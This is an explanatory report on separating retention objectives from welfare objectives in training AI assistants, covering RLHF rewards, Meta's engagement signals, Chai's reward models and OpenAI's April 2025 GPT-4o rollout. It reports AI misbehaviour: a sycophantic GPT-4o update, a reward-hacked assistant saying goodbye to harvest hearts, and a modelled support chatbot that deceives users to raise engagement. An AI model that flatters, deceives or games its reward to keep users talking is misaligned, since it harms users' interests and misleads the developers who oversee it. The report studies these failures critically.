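# Telling retention objectives apart from welfare objectives in the training of AI assistants

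## What it means for training to count a user's leaving as a loss

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models. Developers first train them to predict text, then train them further to raise a score that stands for the quality of a reply. That score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. A developer may present the assistant as serving its users' wellbeing while the score mostly tracks whether they keep using it. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether an assistant was trained for wellbeing or for continued use, because people tend to go back to things that help them.

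Retention and welfare objectives diverge when a conversation ends well. Suppose a user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. The assistant says to boil equal parts water and white vinegar in it, let it stand, and rinse twice. The user writes "thanks, that's all I needed", closes the app, and doesn't need to descale the kettle again for months. Now suppose another version of the assistant gives the same answer but adds a question about the user's other appliances, and the user sends four more messages out of politeness before leaving.

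| What the developer measures | Answer, thanks, gone | Same answer, four more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the user sent | 2 | 5 |
| Session continued past the thanks | No | Yes |
| User came back within seven days | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Kettle is clean | Yes | Yes |
| User's own verdict a week later | Good | Good, minus a few wasted minutes |

### Engagement, retention and welfare

Engagement is any measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent or reactions given. Retention is a narrower measure of whether a user continues a session or comes back within a stated time. Disengagement is when a user ends a conversation, replies minimally or does not return, for any reason. A satisfied exit is disengagement that happens because the user no longer has the need that brought them, as in the kettle example.

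Welfare is how well the user's life goes, and there are two ways to assess it. One is the user's considered judgement, what they would say about the exchange after thinking it over and knowing its consequences. The other is an outcome measured with a validated instrument, such as a loneliness questionnaire. The two will agree when a user asks about kettles, but they may differ for a person who talks to an assistant every night, says on reflection that the habit is worth keeping, and scores a little lonelier each month.

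Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on both. They list long-horizon outcomes such as reduced regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs, and note that psychometric instruments already exist for several of them. They treat momentary approval as an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide. An athlete may hate a training session but be proud of it afterwards, while someone snacking in front of social media may enjoy it but know that it does them no good. They also observe that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better.

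Search engines had to account for users who leave satisfied long before chatbots did. Their engineers had generally counted an abandoned query, one with no click and no follow-up, as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a person who types "1 USD in GBP" and reads the rate off the results page has no reason to click. They sampled abandoned queries from Google's logs in three countries and judged how many a results page alone could in principle have answered. The share ranged from 19% for desktop searches in Japan to 55% for mobile searches in the United States. These are upper bounds based on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted, since the logs did not show whether they had found it. Later work at Microsoft, *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, used data on what was visible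 on the user's screen to build a metric that counts such departures as successes. Collecting extra evidence can therefore partly resolve the ambiguity about why a user left.

Tools for AI assistants interpret a user's leaving in different ways. *TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, lists abruptly ending a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, with the same weight as a thumbs-down. If the kettle user had closed the app without typing "thanks", that rule could have counted them as dissatisfied. The simulated users in *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a test of map assistants, follow rules that separate satisfied exits from dissatisfied ones. One user says "Got it, thanks" and finishes after learning that the café is 200 metres ahead, while another says "Forget it" and finishes because the assistant only stalled. A log that kept only the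 finish marker would not distinguish these two exits.

*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, includes criteria for labelling whether the assistant met the user's intention. The criteria mostly don't depend on whether the user stayed, and a follow-up question can lower the label from "yes" to "partial" if it suggests that the first answer fell short. Under these criteria, the short kettle conversation does at least as well as the long one.

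### How a comparison becomes a reward

The standard way to turn human judgement into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and the process has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. People compare the responses and mark which one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a conversation and a response and puts out a single number.
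4. The assistant writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

In the last step, researchers call the assistant the policy, which is a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward signal. A simpler variant, rejection sampling, generates several responses and trains the assistant on the one that the reward model scores highest.

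The link between comparisons and numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry model. Where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Let A be the kettle answer without the question about other appliances, with a score of 1.2, and B the same answer with the question, with a score of 2.0. The difference r(A) − r(B) is −0.8, and sigmoid(−0.8) is about 0.31, so the reward model predicts that annotators will choose A 31% of the time. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose, which is about 1.17 for A and 0.37 for B. If annotators keep choosing A, training raises r(A) relative to r(B) until the prediction matches their choices.

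*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that only differences in scores matter. Adding 5 to both numbers above leaves the prediction at 31%. Adding any amount to the score of every response to one prompt also leaves the predictions unchanged, so this kind of training does not fix how scores compare between prompts. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding that conversations about kettles score lower than conversations about heartbreak, and learns more from comparing the scores of two responses to the same conversation.

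The person comparing responses is often a paid annotator, and nobody leaves during the comparison, so plain RLHF can only penalise departure indirectly, through features of the text such as a closing question or a hint of more to come. To include departure itself in the reward, the developer has to add data from real or simulated users. Even without that addition, Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

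### Where a retention objective can enter

A retention objective can enter training earliest through the annotators' instructions. A guideline telling them to favour the reply that "keeps the conversation going" would put retention into the data before anyone had used the product. The reward model can also learn to favour something that no guideline mentions. If annotators like friendly replies, and friendly replies tend to end in questions, the model may learn to reward the questions.

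A developer can also add signals from user behaviour. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, sorts reward sources into human and automated feedback, and a deployed product produces a lot of raw material for both. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a social chatbot, combines a preference model with models that predict what users will do. Wu also describes using reward models after training, when the system generates several replies, scores them and shows the user only the best. An auditor who tested the underlying model without that filter would miss its effect.

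Choosing which version to release can also select for retention. A team might train ten candidates on a reward that doesn't include retention, run an A/B test (an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do), and release the one that brought the most users back. The released assistant has then been selected for its return rate, even though that rate was never used in the gradient updates.

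The last items are the system prompt, which is the operator's instructions placed before the conversation, and the product around the assistant, including its notifications and suggested replies. A system prompt can discourage attempts to retain users as well as encourage them. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that includes the English text of a system prompt, instructs the model to respect a user's wish to end the conversation without trying to elicit another turn, and never to ask a person to keep talking.

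Such instructions can change from one version to the next. According to a machine-written comparison in Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the prompt for the next version, Fable 5.1, no longer contains the rules against inviting continued conversation. The comparison does not mention the line about users who are ready to leave, which Willison had identified in April 2026 as an addition since the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt. Perhaps training had made the dropped rules unnecessary, or perhaps the company cared less about them. They may also have moved to unpublished instructions, since Willison found that the model receives blocks of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. We cannot tell from the prompt alone which explanation is right, and it contains no information about the reward.

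The same goes for the other places. Suppose the preference model scores the kettle answer that stops 0.3 points higher than the one with the extra question, and an added model that predicts return visits scores the answer with the extra question 0.5 points higher. If the developer gives the return model a weight of 0.5, it contributes 0.25 points and the answer that stops still wins. At a weight of 1, it contributes 0.5 points and the answer with the extra question wins. An auditor with full access to the preference model would have found no problem with it in either case, so clearing one component is useful but doesn't clear the others.

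### Intention, reward and behaviour

People often ask whether an assistant "is designed to keep you hooked". This combines three questions: what the company intends, what the training rewards, and what the finished model tends to do. Each needs different evidence. Internal documents and public statements are evidence about what the company intends. Finding out what the training rewards requires access to the scoring or the data behind it. Anyone who can run enough conversations can study how the model behaves.

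The answers can differ, as they did in a 2025 case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company's published specification for model behaviour explicitly discouraged this, but the training had gained an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the A/B tests, whose metrics included ratings and usage patterns, looked good, and the company released the update. It later changed the system prompt as a quick fix before fully restoring the earlier version.

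That was a case of sycophancy, and OpenAI's account does not describe return visits as a training reward. But the case does show that a reward can work against its designers' good intentions. A model's behaviour may not match its reward either. It may try to stop users from leaving because it learned the habits of chatty people from its training text, even without a retention reward, and a small retention reward may have no visible effect on behaviour. An assistant begging someone to stay is a good reason to look at its training, but not enough to show what the training rewarded.

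### The satisfied-exit test

An objective counts leaving itself as a loss if the score is lower when the user leaves than when they stay, even though the user's need and how fully the assistant has met it are the same. In the kettle example, a count of messages penalizes leaving in this way, but a check on the limescale does not.

The test is informative only if it compares conversations that met the user's needs equally well. Many people leave because the assistant didn't help them, so even a score that doesn't penalize leaving itself will be lower, on average, for conversations that end early. If a reward model sees only text, a practical test is to compare its scores for two equally complete replies to the same conversation, one that lets the user leave and one that tries to get another message.

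"Fulfilment" has to mean that the user's need was met, though, and a completed task is only rough evidence of that. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users who want help in different ways, scores needs and task completion separately. In one case the user needed to postpone a choice and the assistant let them, so it got full marks for needs but zero for the task, because it had recorded no choice. On health questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 98.54 for meeting the user's needs but only 41.00 for drawing out missing medical history. A user in that position could leave content and still lack something important, so a score that falls when they leave may be tracking their welfare.

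*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an objective that fails the test outright. An emotional-support chatbot earns 1 if the user engages and 0 if not, whether or not the user needs support. The user needs support with probability p and engages only if they believe the chance that they need it is at least x. When p is below x, a user who is told nothing doesn't engage. The chatbot's best strategy is then to tell everyone who needs support that they need it, and to say the same to a fraction p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x of those who don't. With p at 0.3 and x at 0.5, it misleads about 43% of the users who don't need support, and engagement rises from zero to 60% of users.

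In this model, the chatbot leaves users' average payoff unchanged, because the gains to people who needed help exactly cancel the losses to those it misled. A trial that compared average welfare with and without the chatbot would find no difference. The satisfied-exit test would detect the problem, because training scores a user who is fine as 0 if they leave and 1 if they are kept talking. The cancellation depends on the model's assumptions, including that users know how often the chatbot lies and adjust for it. Real users probably don't, and would do worse.

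The test is hardest to apply when the user came for the conversation itself. Someone who opens an app for company has no task to finish, such as removing limescale, and it may be unclear at any given minute whether their need has been met. In such cases, the test is clearest when the user says goodnight, because a reply that says goodnight back can be compared with one that asks them to stay.

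## How user behaviour is turned into a training reward

In *CharacterFlywheel*, released in March 2026, Meta explains how it used users' behaviour to train AI characters for social chat. Users create, share and chat with the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta contrasts the product with general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. The results are evidence about social character chat, and showing that anyone trains a general assistant this way would require separate evidence.

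The engineers built 15 versions on top of Llama 3.1, Meta's own language model, and launched the product publicly after the seventh. Their stated goal is to raise two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages, averaged over users, so someone who chats on two days of a seven-day test contributes 2/7. Depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at all, and the statistical appendix suggests that the total counts messages sent. Depth can rise when a product loses its lightest users. If three users send 2, 10 and 30 messages, depth is 14, and if the first of them stops coming, it rises to 20.

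### From chat logs to a trained character

A training algorithm can't optimise a model directly for breadth or depth, because both depend on what people do over a week and provide no gradient. Meta therefore trains reward models as stand-ins. Its engineers start with logs of real conversations, filter them for privacy and safety, thin out near-duplicates and balance the rest. At least 10% of the sample must be opening turns, and no character can account for more than 3%. They also balance short conversations against long ones, partly with the retention of heavy users in mind.

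Trained annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two candidate replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. Some work from logged conversations, while others chat with the character themselves. The annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite weak replies. Their instructions therefore introduce engagement into the pipeline before any model has learned from a user's behaviour.

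The rankings train a Bradley-Terry preference model, with the same kind of loss as in the kettle example. They provide only a weak signal. Where three annotators agreed on the better of two replies, the trained model picked that reply about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a baseline without this training. When the label came from one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy was about 59% with or without the training. Meta also trained classifiers on production logs to predict whether users would continue the conversation after a reply, react with a heart, give a thumbs up or down, or write feedback.

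Meta then applies rejection sampling to the logged conversations, adding the best-scoring reply to the training set only if it also clears a threshold. It fine-tunes the character model on these replies, mixed with safety data, image-generation data and some of the data used to train Llama 3.1. A small round of preference training then addresses urgent safety and style problems.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The engineers stop a conversation partway through, and the preference model scores only the next reply. The score therefore cannot reflect whether the user was glad a week later to have had the conversation.

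The engineers first looked for difficult conversations to train on by picking those with the lowest average scores. This selected role-play and romantic chats about four times too often, because longer conversations scored systematically lower whatever the quality of the replies. Lambert warned of this problem with comparing scores between prompts. The engineers then switched to conversations in which the scores of different replies varied most.

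Training can also strengthen a habit that is not rewarded. In one experiment, engineers stripped every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. An assistant that increasingly asks people to stay could have picked up the habit in the same way, without being rewarded for it.

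### What p(continue) makes of a goodnight

The classifier that bears most directly on leaving is p(continue), the predicted probability that the user sends another message within 10 minutes of a reply. To train it, Meta gives each logged reply a label s, which is 1 if the user carried on in that time and 0 otherwise, and minimises

−[s log(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − u)],

where u is the classifier's prediction.

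Suppose a user tells a character that they have an early start and says goodnight. The character wishes them luck, and the user puts the phone down without replying. The label is 0. If the classifier had predicted 0.4, its penalty would be −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. A prediction of 0.1 would have reduced the penalty to about 0.11. After many such examples, the classifier learns to give low scores to replies that let users end the conversation. If the character had instead answered "Goodnight! I never told you who was at the door, though", and the user had asked who it was, the label would have been 1.

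On its own, p(continue) fails the satisfied-exit test. It also doesn't separate good reasons for leaving or staying from bad ones. A response gets a 0 whether the user leaves in disgust, leaves happy, or leaves and comes back an hour later. It gets a 1 if the user writes "that's not what I asked". If the kettle answer had been wrong and the user had written back to complain, it would have earned a better label than a right answer that the user read before closing the app.

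p(continue) had a limited role in Meta's pipeline. Of the five signals the engineers tried, they kept only p(continue) and p(thumb up), and used these only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. The selected replies were used in fine-tuning, so p(continue) had some influence on the finished model. Meta's account doesn't state its weight in the ranking, and an outsider can't work out how often it changed which reply was selected.

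The engineers give four reasons for keeping these signals out of reinforcement learning. Users tend to rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs ratings scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also often give a thumbs up as they sign off, when flattery and pleasantries are common, and the engineers compare the result to the sycophancy that appeared in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply. The classifiers also give too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

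All four reasons concern how easily a model could exploit the signals, not whether a user might be better off leaving. The two remaining signals probably conflict when a user says goodbye, since a warm farewell attracts thumbs-up ratings but ends the conversation.

The p(continue) signal may still have influenced reinforcement learning, even though it wasn't used there directly. In a small study, the engineers found that both surviving signals correlated highly with the preference model and produced similar win rates between versions. Replies that annotators call engaging may largely be the ones that keep people talking. But agreement about which version is better overall doesn't show how the preference model scores a particular farewell.

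### Engagement gains and the version that failed

After the launch, Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Meta reported that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (V14) and 19.4% in depth (V13). The full results show that six versions raised both measures, while V8 raised depth but slightly lowered breadth, and V12 raised breadth but lowered depth.

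The reward also doesn't account for all of the gains. V9 introduced image generation on request, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth over text-only chat, compared with a total gain in breadth of 1.73% for V9. In V10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, and the engineers say this was the main driver of engagement in that version.

V12 is the most instructive of the eight versions. Before release, the engineers compute a win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's on the same prompts. Successful versions had mostly scored between 50% and 65%. V12 reached 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. With real users, its breadth was flat, at +0.05%, and its depth fell by 2.9%. The engineers concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model into a region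 where the reward model's scores no longer predicted user behaviour well.

Meta responded by setting a ceiling on win rates, which should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%. It also treats a wide gap between win rates on the two kinds of prompt as a warning. Meta says later versions kept to this, but its results list V14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1% on user traffic. The ceiling therefore looks more like a rule of thumb than a point at which the reward model breaks down.

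V12 counted as a failure because people used it less. If it had kept users chatting for longer without doing them any good, it would have passed the same checks. Meta names wellbeing as one purpose of the product, along with entertainment and social connection, but the engineers measured no welfare outcome. They tracked safety violations, needless refusals, preachy tone, how well characters followed instructions, and scores on standard benchmarks. They did not ask users whether the conversations had been good for them or give them a loneliness or life-satisfaction questionnaire.

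### A reward for hearts that taught goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta had trained a model called P[Love] to predict whether a user of its general assistant, Meta AI, would react to a reply with a heart. Unlike the character team, the researchers used this prediction directly as a reward, alongside those for helpfulness and safety.

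They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Among new users, a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later, after controlling for some measures of first-day use. If the chance of returning were otherwise 20%, 8% higher odds would make it about 21%. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations between users, and people who like the product may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

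Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers raised the share of such replies to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] score predicted the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and released them to randomly chosen users.

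| Weight on P[Love] | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain took hearts from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. The last column of the table reflects reward hacking. People often send a heart as they sign off, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. In a sample comparison, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

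This complicates the search for retention objectives. The team chose its signal partly because it was linked to return visits, yet training on it produced a model that said goodbye to users more often. An auditor who looked only for hooks and pleas to stay would have found fewer than before and might have concluded that the assistant was serving its users. But a user who says hello and is told goodbye hasn't been helped, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight. Han and colleagues give no return rates for the three versions, so it is unclear whether the extra hearts led to more return visits.

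They suggest that, instead of adding the two scores together, a developer could maximise P[Love] only among replies that already score high on helpfulness. They expect a helpfulness model to penalise a goodbye unless the user plausibly wants to end the conversation. This comes close to rewarding a farewell only when the user's need has been met.

### Chai's experiments and the return visit

Companion apps were training on user behaviour before either of these projects. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research did it with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards. The engineering is now dated, but the labelling rule shows how training can treat a user's departure as a failure. The researchers assumed that the last replies before a user stopped had not been engaging and that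 all earlier ones had. A reply counted as a success if it drew at least K further messages.

In the short kettle conversation, the assistant answers, the user says thanks and the assistant says something polite. With K = 1, the answer counts as engaging because the user replied to it, and only the closing pleasantry counts as a failure. With K = 2, which worked best in Chai's tests, the answer also counts as a failure because only one user message followed it, so training treats it as an example to avoid even though it got the kettle clean.

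Chai used this reward to select replies, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In a 30-day experiment, the researchers tested reward models with different targets on separate groups of new users and compared each with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
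|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for the reply to be regenerated | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Aiming for longer conversations produced the longest ones, but avoiding replies that users rejected increased return visits by twice as much. Session length and return visits are evidently different things, and return visits seem to depend more on whether users liked the replies. This favours return visits as a measure, though users of a companion app can like a reply without benefiting from it. Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the replies say. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

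*A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* gives a more recent account of the same approach in MiniMax's role-play apps, Talkie and Xingye. The company applies RLHF to signals that include how often users regenerate replies and how long they stay. It treats session length as a highly reliable predictor of satisfaction and the number of turns as a weaker one. To test new models, it has two AI models talk to each other for 100 turns and checks, among other things, whether the character offers "hooks" that invite a reply. The model playing the user never ends the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well the character handles a user leaving.

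### Six signals and two kinds of user

Developers can choose other signals, and their choice largely determines how a user's leaving affects the reward. The table compares a satisfied exit with a compulsive stay, in which a user keeps chatting longer than they would endorse on reflection.

| Signal | What it measures | When the developer collects it | Satisfied exit | Compulsive stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
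| Continuation | Whether the user sends another message | Within minutes of each reply | Low: the last reply scores 0 | High: every reply but the last scores 1 |
| Emoji reaction | Warmth towards one reply | During the chat, often at a goodbye | Usually nothing; high if the user parts with a heart | Usually nothing; high if the user is fond of the character |
| Thumbs rating | Approval of one reply | During the chat, often at the end | Usually nothing; high if the user bothers to rate | High if the user enjoys the moment |
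| Next-day return | Whether the user opens the app again | A day later | Low, unless a new need comes up | High |
| Task completion | Whether the user got what they came for | At the end of the chat | High | No credit for extra turns; unclear if there was no task |
| Delayed survey | The user's considered verdict, or a validated score | Days or weeks later | High, if the user answers | Low if the user regrets it or is worse off, and answers |

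Continuation and next-day return both score a user who stays compulsively above one who leaves satisfied. The length of the window matters less than it may seem, because a person with nothing more to ask scores 0 whether the window is 10 minutes, as in *CharacterFlywheel*, or six hours, as in the classifier trained in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026). Hearts and thumbs don't count leaving as a loss, but most people never give them.

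Task completion does better on the kettle question, and developers can estimate it partly from what users write. People who get a wrong answer often repeat the question or correct the assistant. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether such messages carry usable information. They planted errors in good answers, wrote the kind of complaint a user might make, and had models repair the answers with and without the complaint. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the complaint and 42.7% without it. A large model fixed 95.6% with it and 86.3% without it.

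A reward based on corrections would at least lower the score when a user replies "that didn't work", whereas p(continue) raises it. It would still miss users who give up without saying so. A developer who counted every silence as a success would be making the opposite mistake to Chai, which counts every reply as one.

Having a language model judge completion doesn't fully solve this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a strong model to compare pairs of repairs in which the one made with the user's complaint had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. When the large model had written the repairs, the judge chose the working one only 54.6% of the time. On complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, although the automated check used there to decide whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. An automated judge can evidently rate a polished answer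 above a correct one, and a reward based on its ratings would have the same bias.

### Training on how things turn out

The delayed survey comes closest to measuring welfare, and Anderson and colleagues want developers to train on such measures. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary assistant could stay as it is for summaries and code. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A reward that scores one reply at a time never penalises that repetition.

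Users of this mode could agree to follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would first use the answers for evaluation, then for training once researchers had validated them. The position paper describes three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is a set of markers that a developer can score on a single reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective or keeps sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would have to show that these markers predict outcomes people care about. The markers are still proxies, and a model could learn to produce them by rote, much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye.

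A costlier option is a value model, which reads a conversation in progress and predicts how things will eventually turn out. Training can then give each reply credit for changing the prediction, a method known as potential-based shaping. Suppose the predicted outcome starts at 0.5 and a good reply lifts it to 0.7. That reply earns 0.2, and five replies of padding that leave the prediction at 0.7 earn nothing. When the real outcome arrives, it replaces the last prediction. In the simplest version, without discounting, the total for the conversation is the real outcome minus the first prediction:

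total = outcome − V(start),

where V(start) is the value model's prediction at the beginning. The number of turns has dropped out. A user who is helped and leaves therefore earns the assistant as much as one who is helped equally and lingers. The method leaves open what the outcome should be, though. If a developer trained the value model to predict return visits, the same arithmetic would spread a retention objective over every reply.

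The signal that takes the most work to collect comes from comparing whole conversations, favouring those that ended in less regret or greater clarity over those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". This avoids working out exactly how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but it requires collecting outcomes over time.

The first practical obstacle is collecting data on users' welfare. The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, write in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) that they cannot measure changes in depression scores at the scale they need, because surveys burden users and many drop out, whereas the app logs each return automatically. Many people drop out even when researchers pay them to take part. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, 1,182 people completed the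 first survey and only 439 of them (37.1%) completed the second. Those who drop out may well differ from those who answer, since someone who got what they needed and deleted the app has little reason to fill in its questionnaire.

Surveys are still feasible for choosing between two finished versions. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in life satisfaction, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, requires about 1,570 completed surveys per version. At a 37% response rate, a company would have to invite about 4,200 people per version, which is few for a product with millions of users. Non-response could still bias the comparison, but the cost of the surveys alone doesn't justify skipping it.

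Training is harder because the algorithm has to assign credit to individual replies. A person who reads 800 replies in a month and then answers one survey gives a single number for all of them, and a new job or a break-up during that month may have affected the number more than any reply did. Anderson and colleagues expect training to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful, usually engagement or approval in the moment. Asking people to judge replies in hindsight, after seeing simulated consequences, would provide a reward sooner, but the reward would depend on the simulation.

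Privacy is another difficulty, since tracking someone's relationships and moods for weeks to improve a product can become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and ask that as little data as possible be collected, with consent. They also point out that engagement and retention already affect people's long-run outcomes, and that no one audits the effect.

They find paternalism the hardest objection to remove, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. In their design, users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and can overrule it at any time. Providers would also have to disclose what each mode optimises for, so an auditor could check the assistant's behaviour against a stated objective. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. An opt-in mode also reaches only those who choose it,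 and the most compulsive users may be the least likely to switch on an assistant that would sometimes tell them to stop.

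## How return rates decide which model is released

A developer that chooses between finished candidate models by their return rates selects for retention, even if no reward model scored return visits. This works like rejection sampling, except that the developer picks the best of several models instead of replies. The effect on the released assistant depends on how many candidates there are and how closely their other traits correlate with return rates.

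### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a company has ten candidates. They differ in how often users come back, which the company measures, and in how often they answer a goodnight with a new question, which it doesn't. Put both quantities on a scale where the average candidate scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that they follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the candidate with the best return rate therefore moves the unmeasured habit by

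0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations.

The rest of the variation in the habit has nothing to do with return rates, so it averages out to zero.

If the candidates answer a user's goodnight with a new question 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the winner's expected rate is about 23%. Few users would notice the difference. But if the company builds each new set of ten candidates from the previous winner, and each set varies as much as the first, the rate reaches about 35% after five releases, even if nobody intends it.

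The effect grows with the number of candidates, though slowly.

| Candidates compared | Winner's average lead in return rate | Shift in the unmeasured habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Sampling error weakens the effect of selection. If it accounts for half the variance in the measured return rates, the shift with ten candidates falls to about 0.54. Selection is also more limited than training. It can't produce a habit that none of the candidates has, and choosing among ten adds at most 3.3 bits of information about users to the product, while reward training can use millions of labelled replies.

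Selecting models by return rate can also strengthen good traits. If accurate answers bring people back, it makes the assistant more accurate. A company that looks only at return rates doesn't know which traits it is strengthening.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best-documented case of a release decision going wrong in this way. OpenAI published its own account within days, but the claim that return visits influenced the choice comes from employees who spoke to the *New York Times* months later.

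OpenAI says the new reward for thumbs ratings was one of several changes, along with work on memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI believes that only the combination weakened the primary reward signal enough to allow sycophancy.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts chat with the model, checked its safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI gave the favourable A/B results more weight than its expert testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

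The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. It could measure that satisfaction by asking users weeks later whether the assistant had helped them. It could also count how many were still using the assistant, which would make retention more important than before.

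Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the employees' account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers had created many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

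Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found that it did too much to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. The reporters write that performance metrics took priority over this warning.

The two accounts agree in outline but differ on one point that matters to an auditor. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, and the dated messages would show whether it did.

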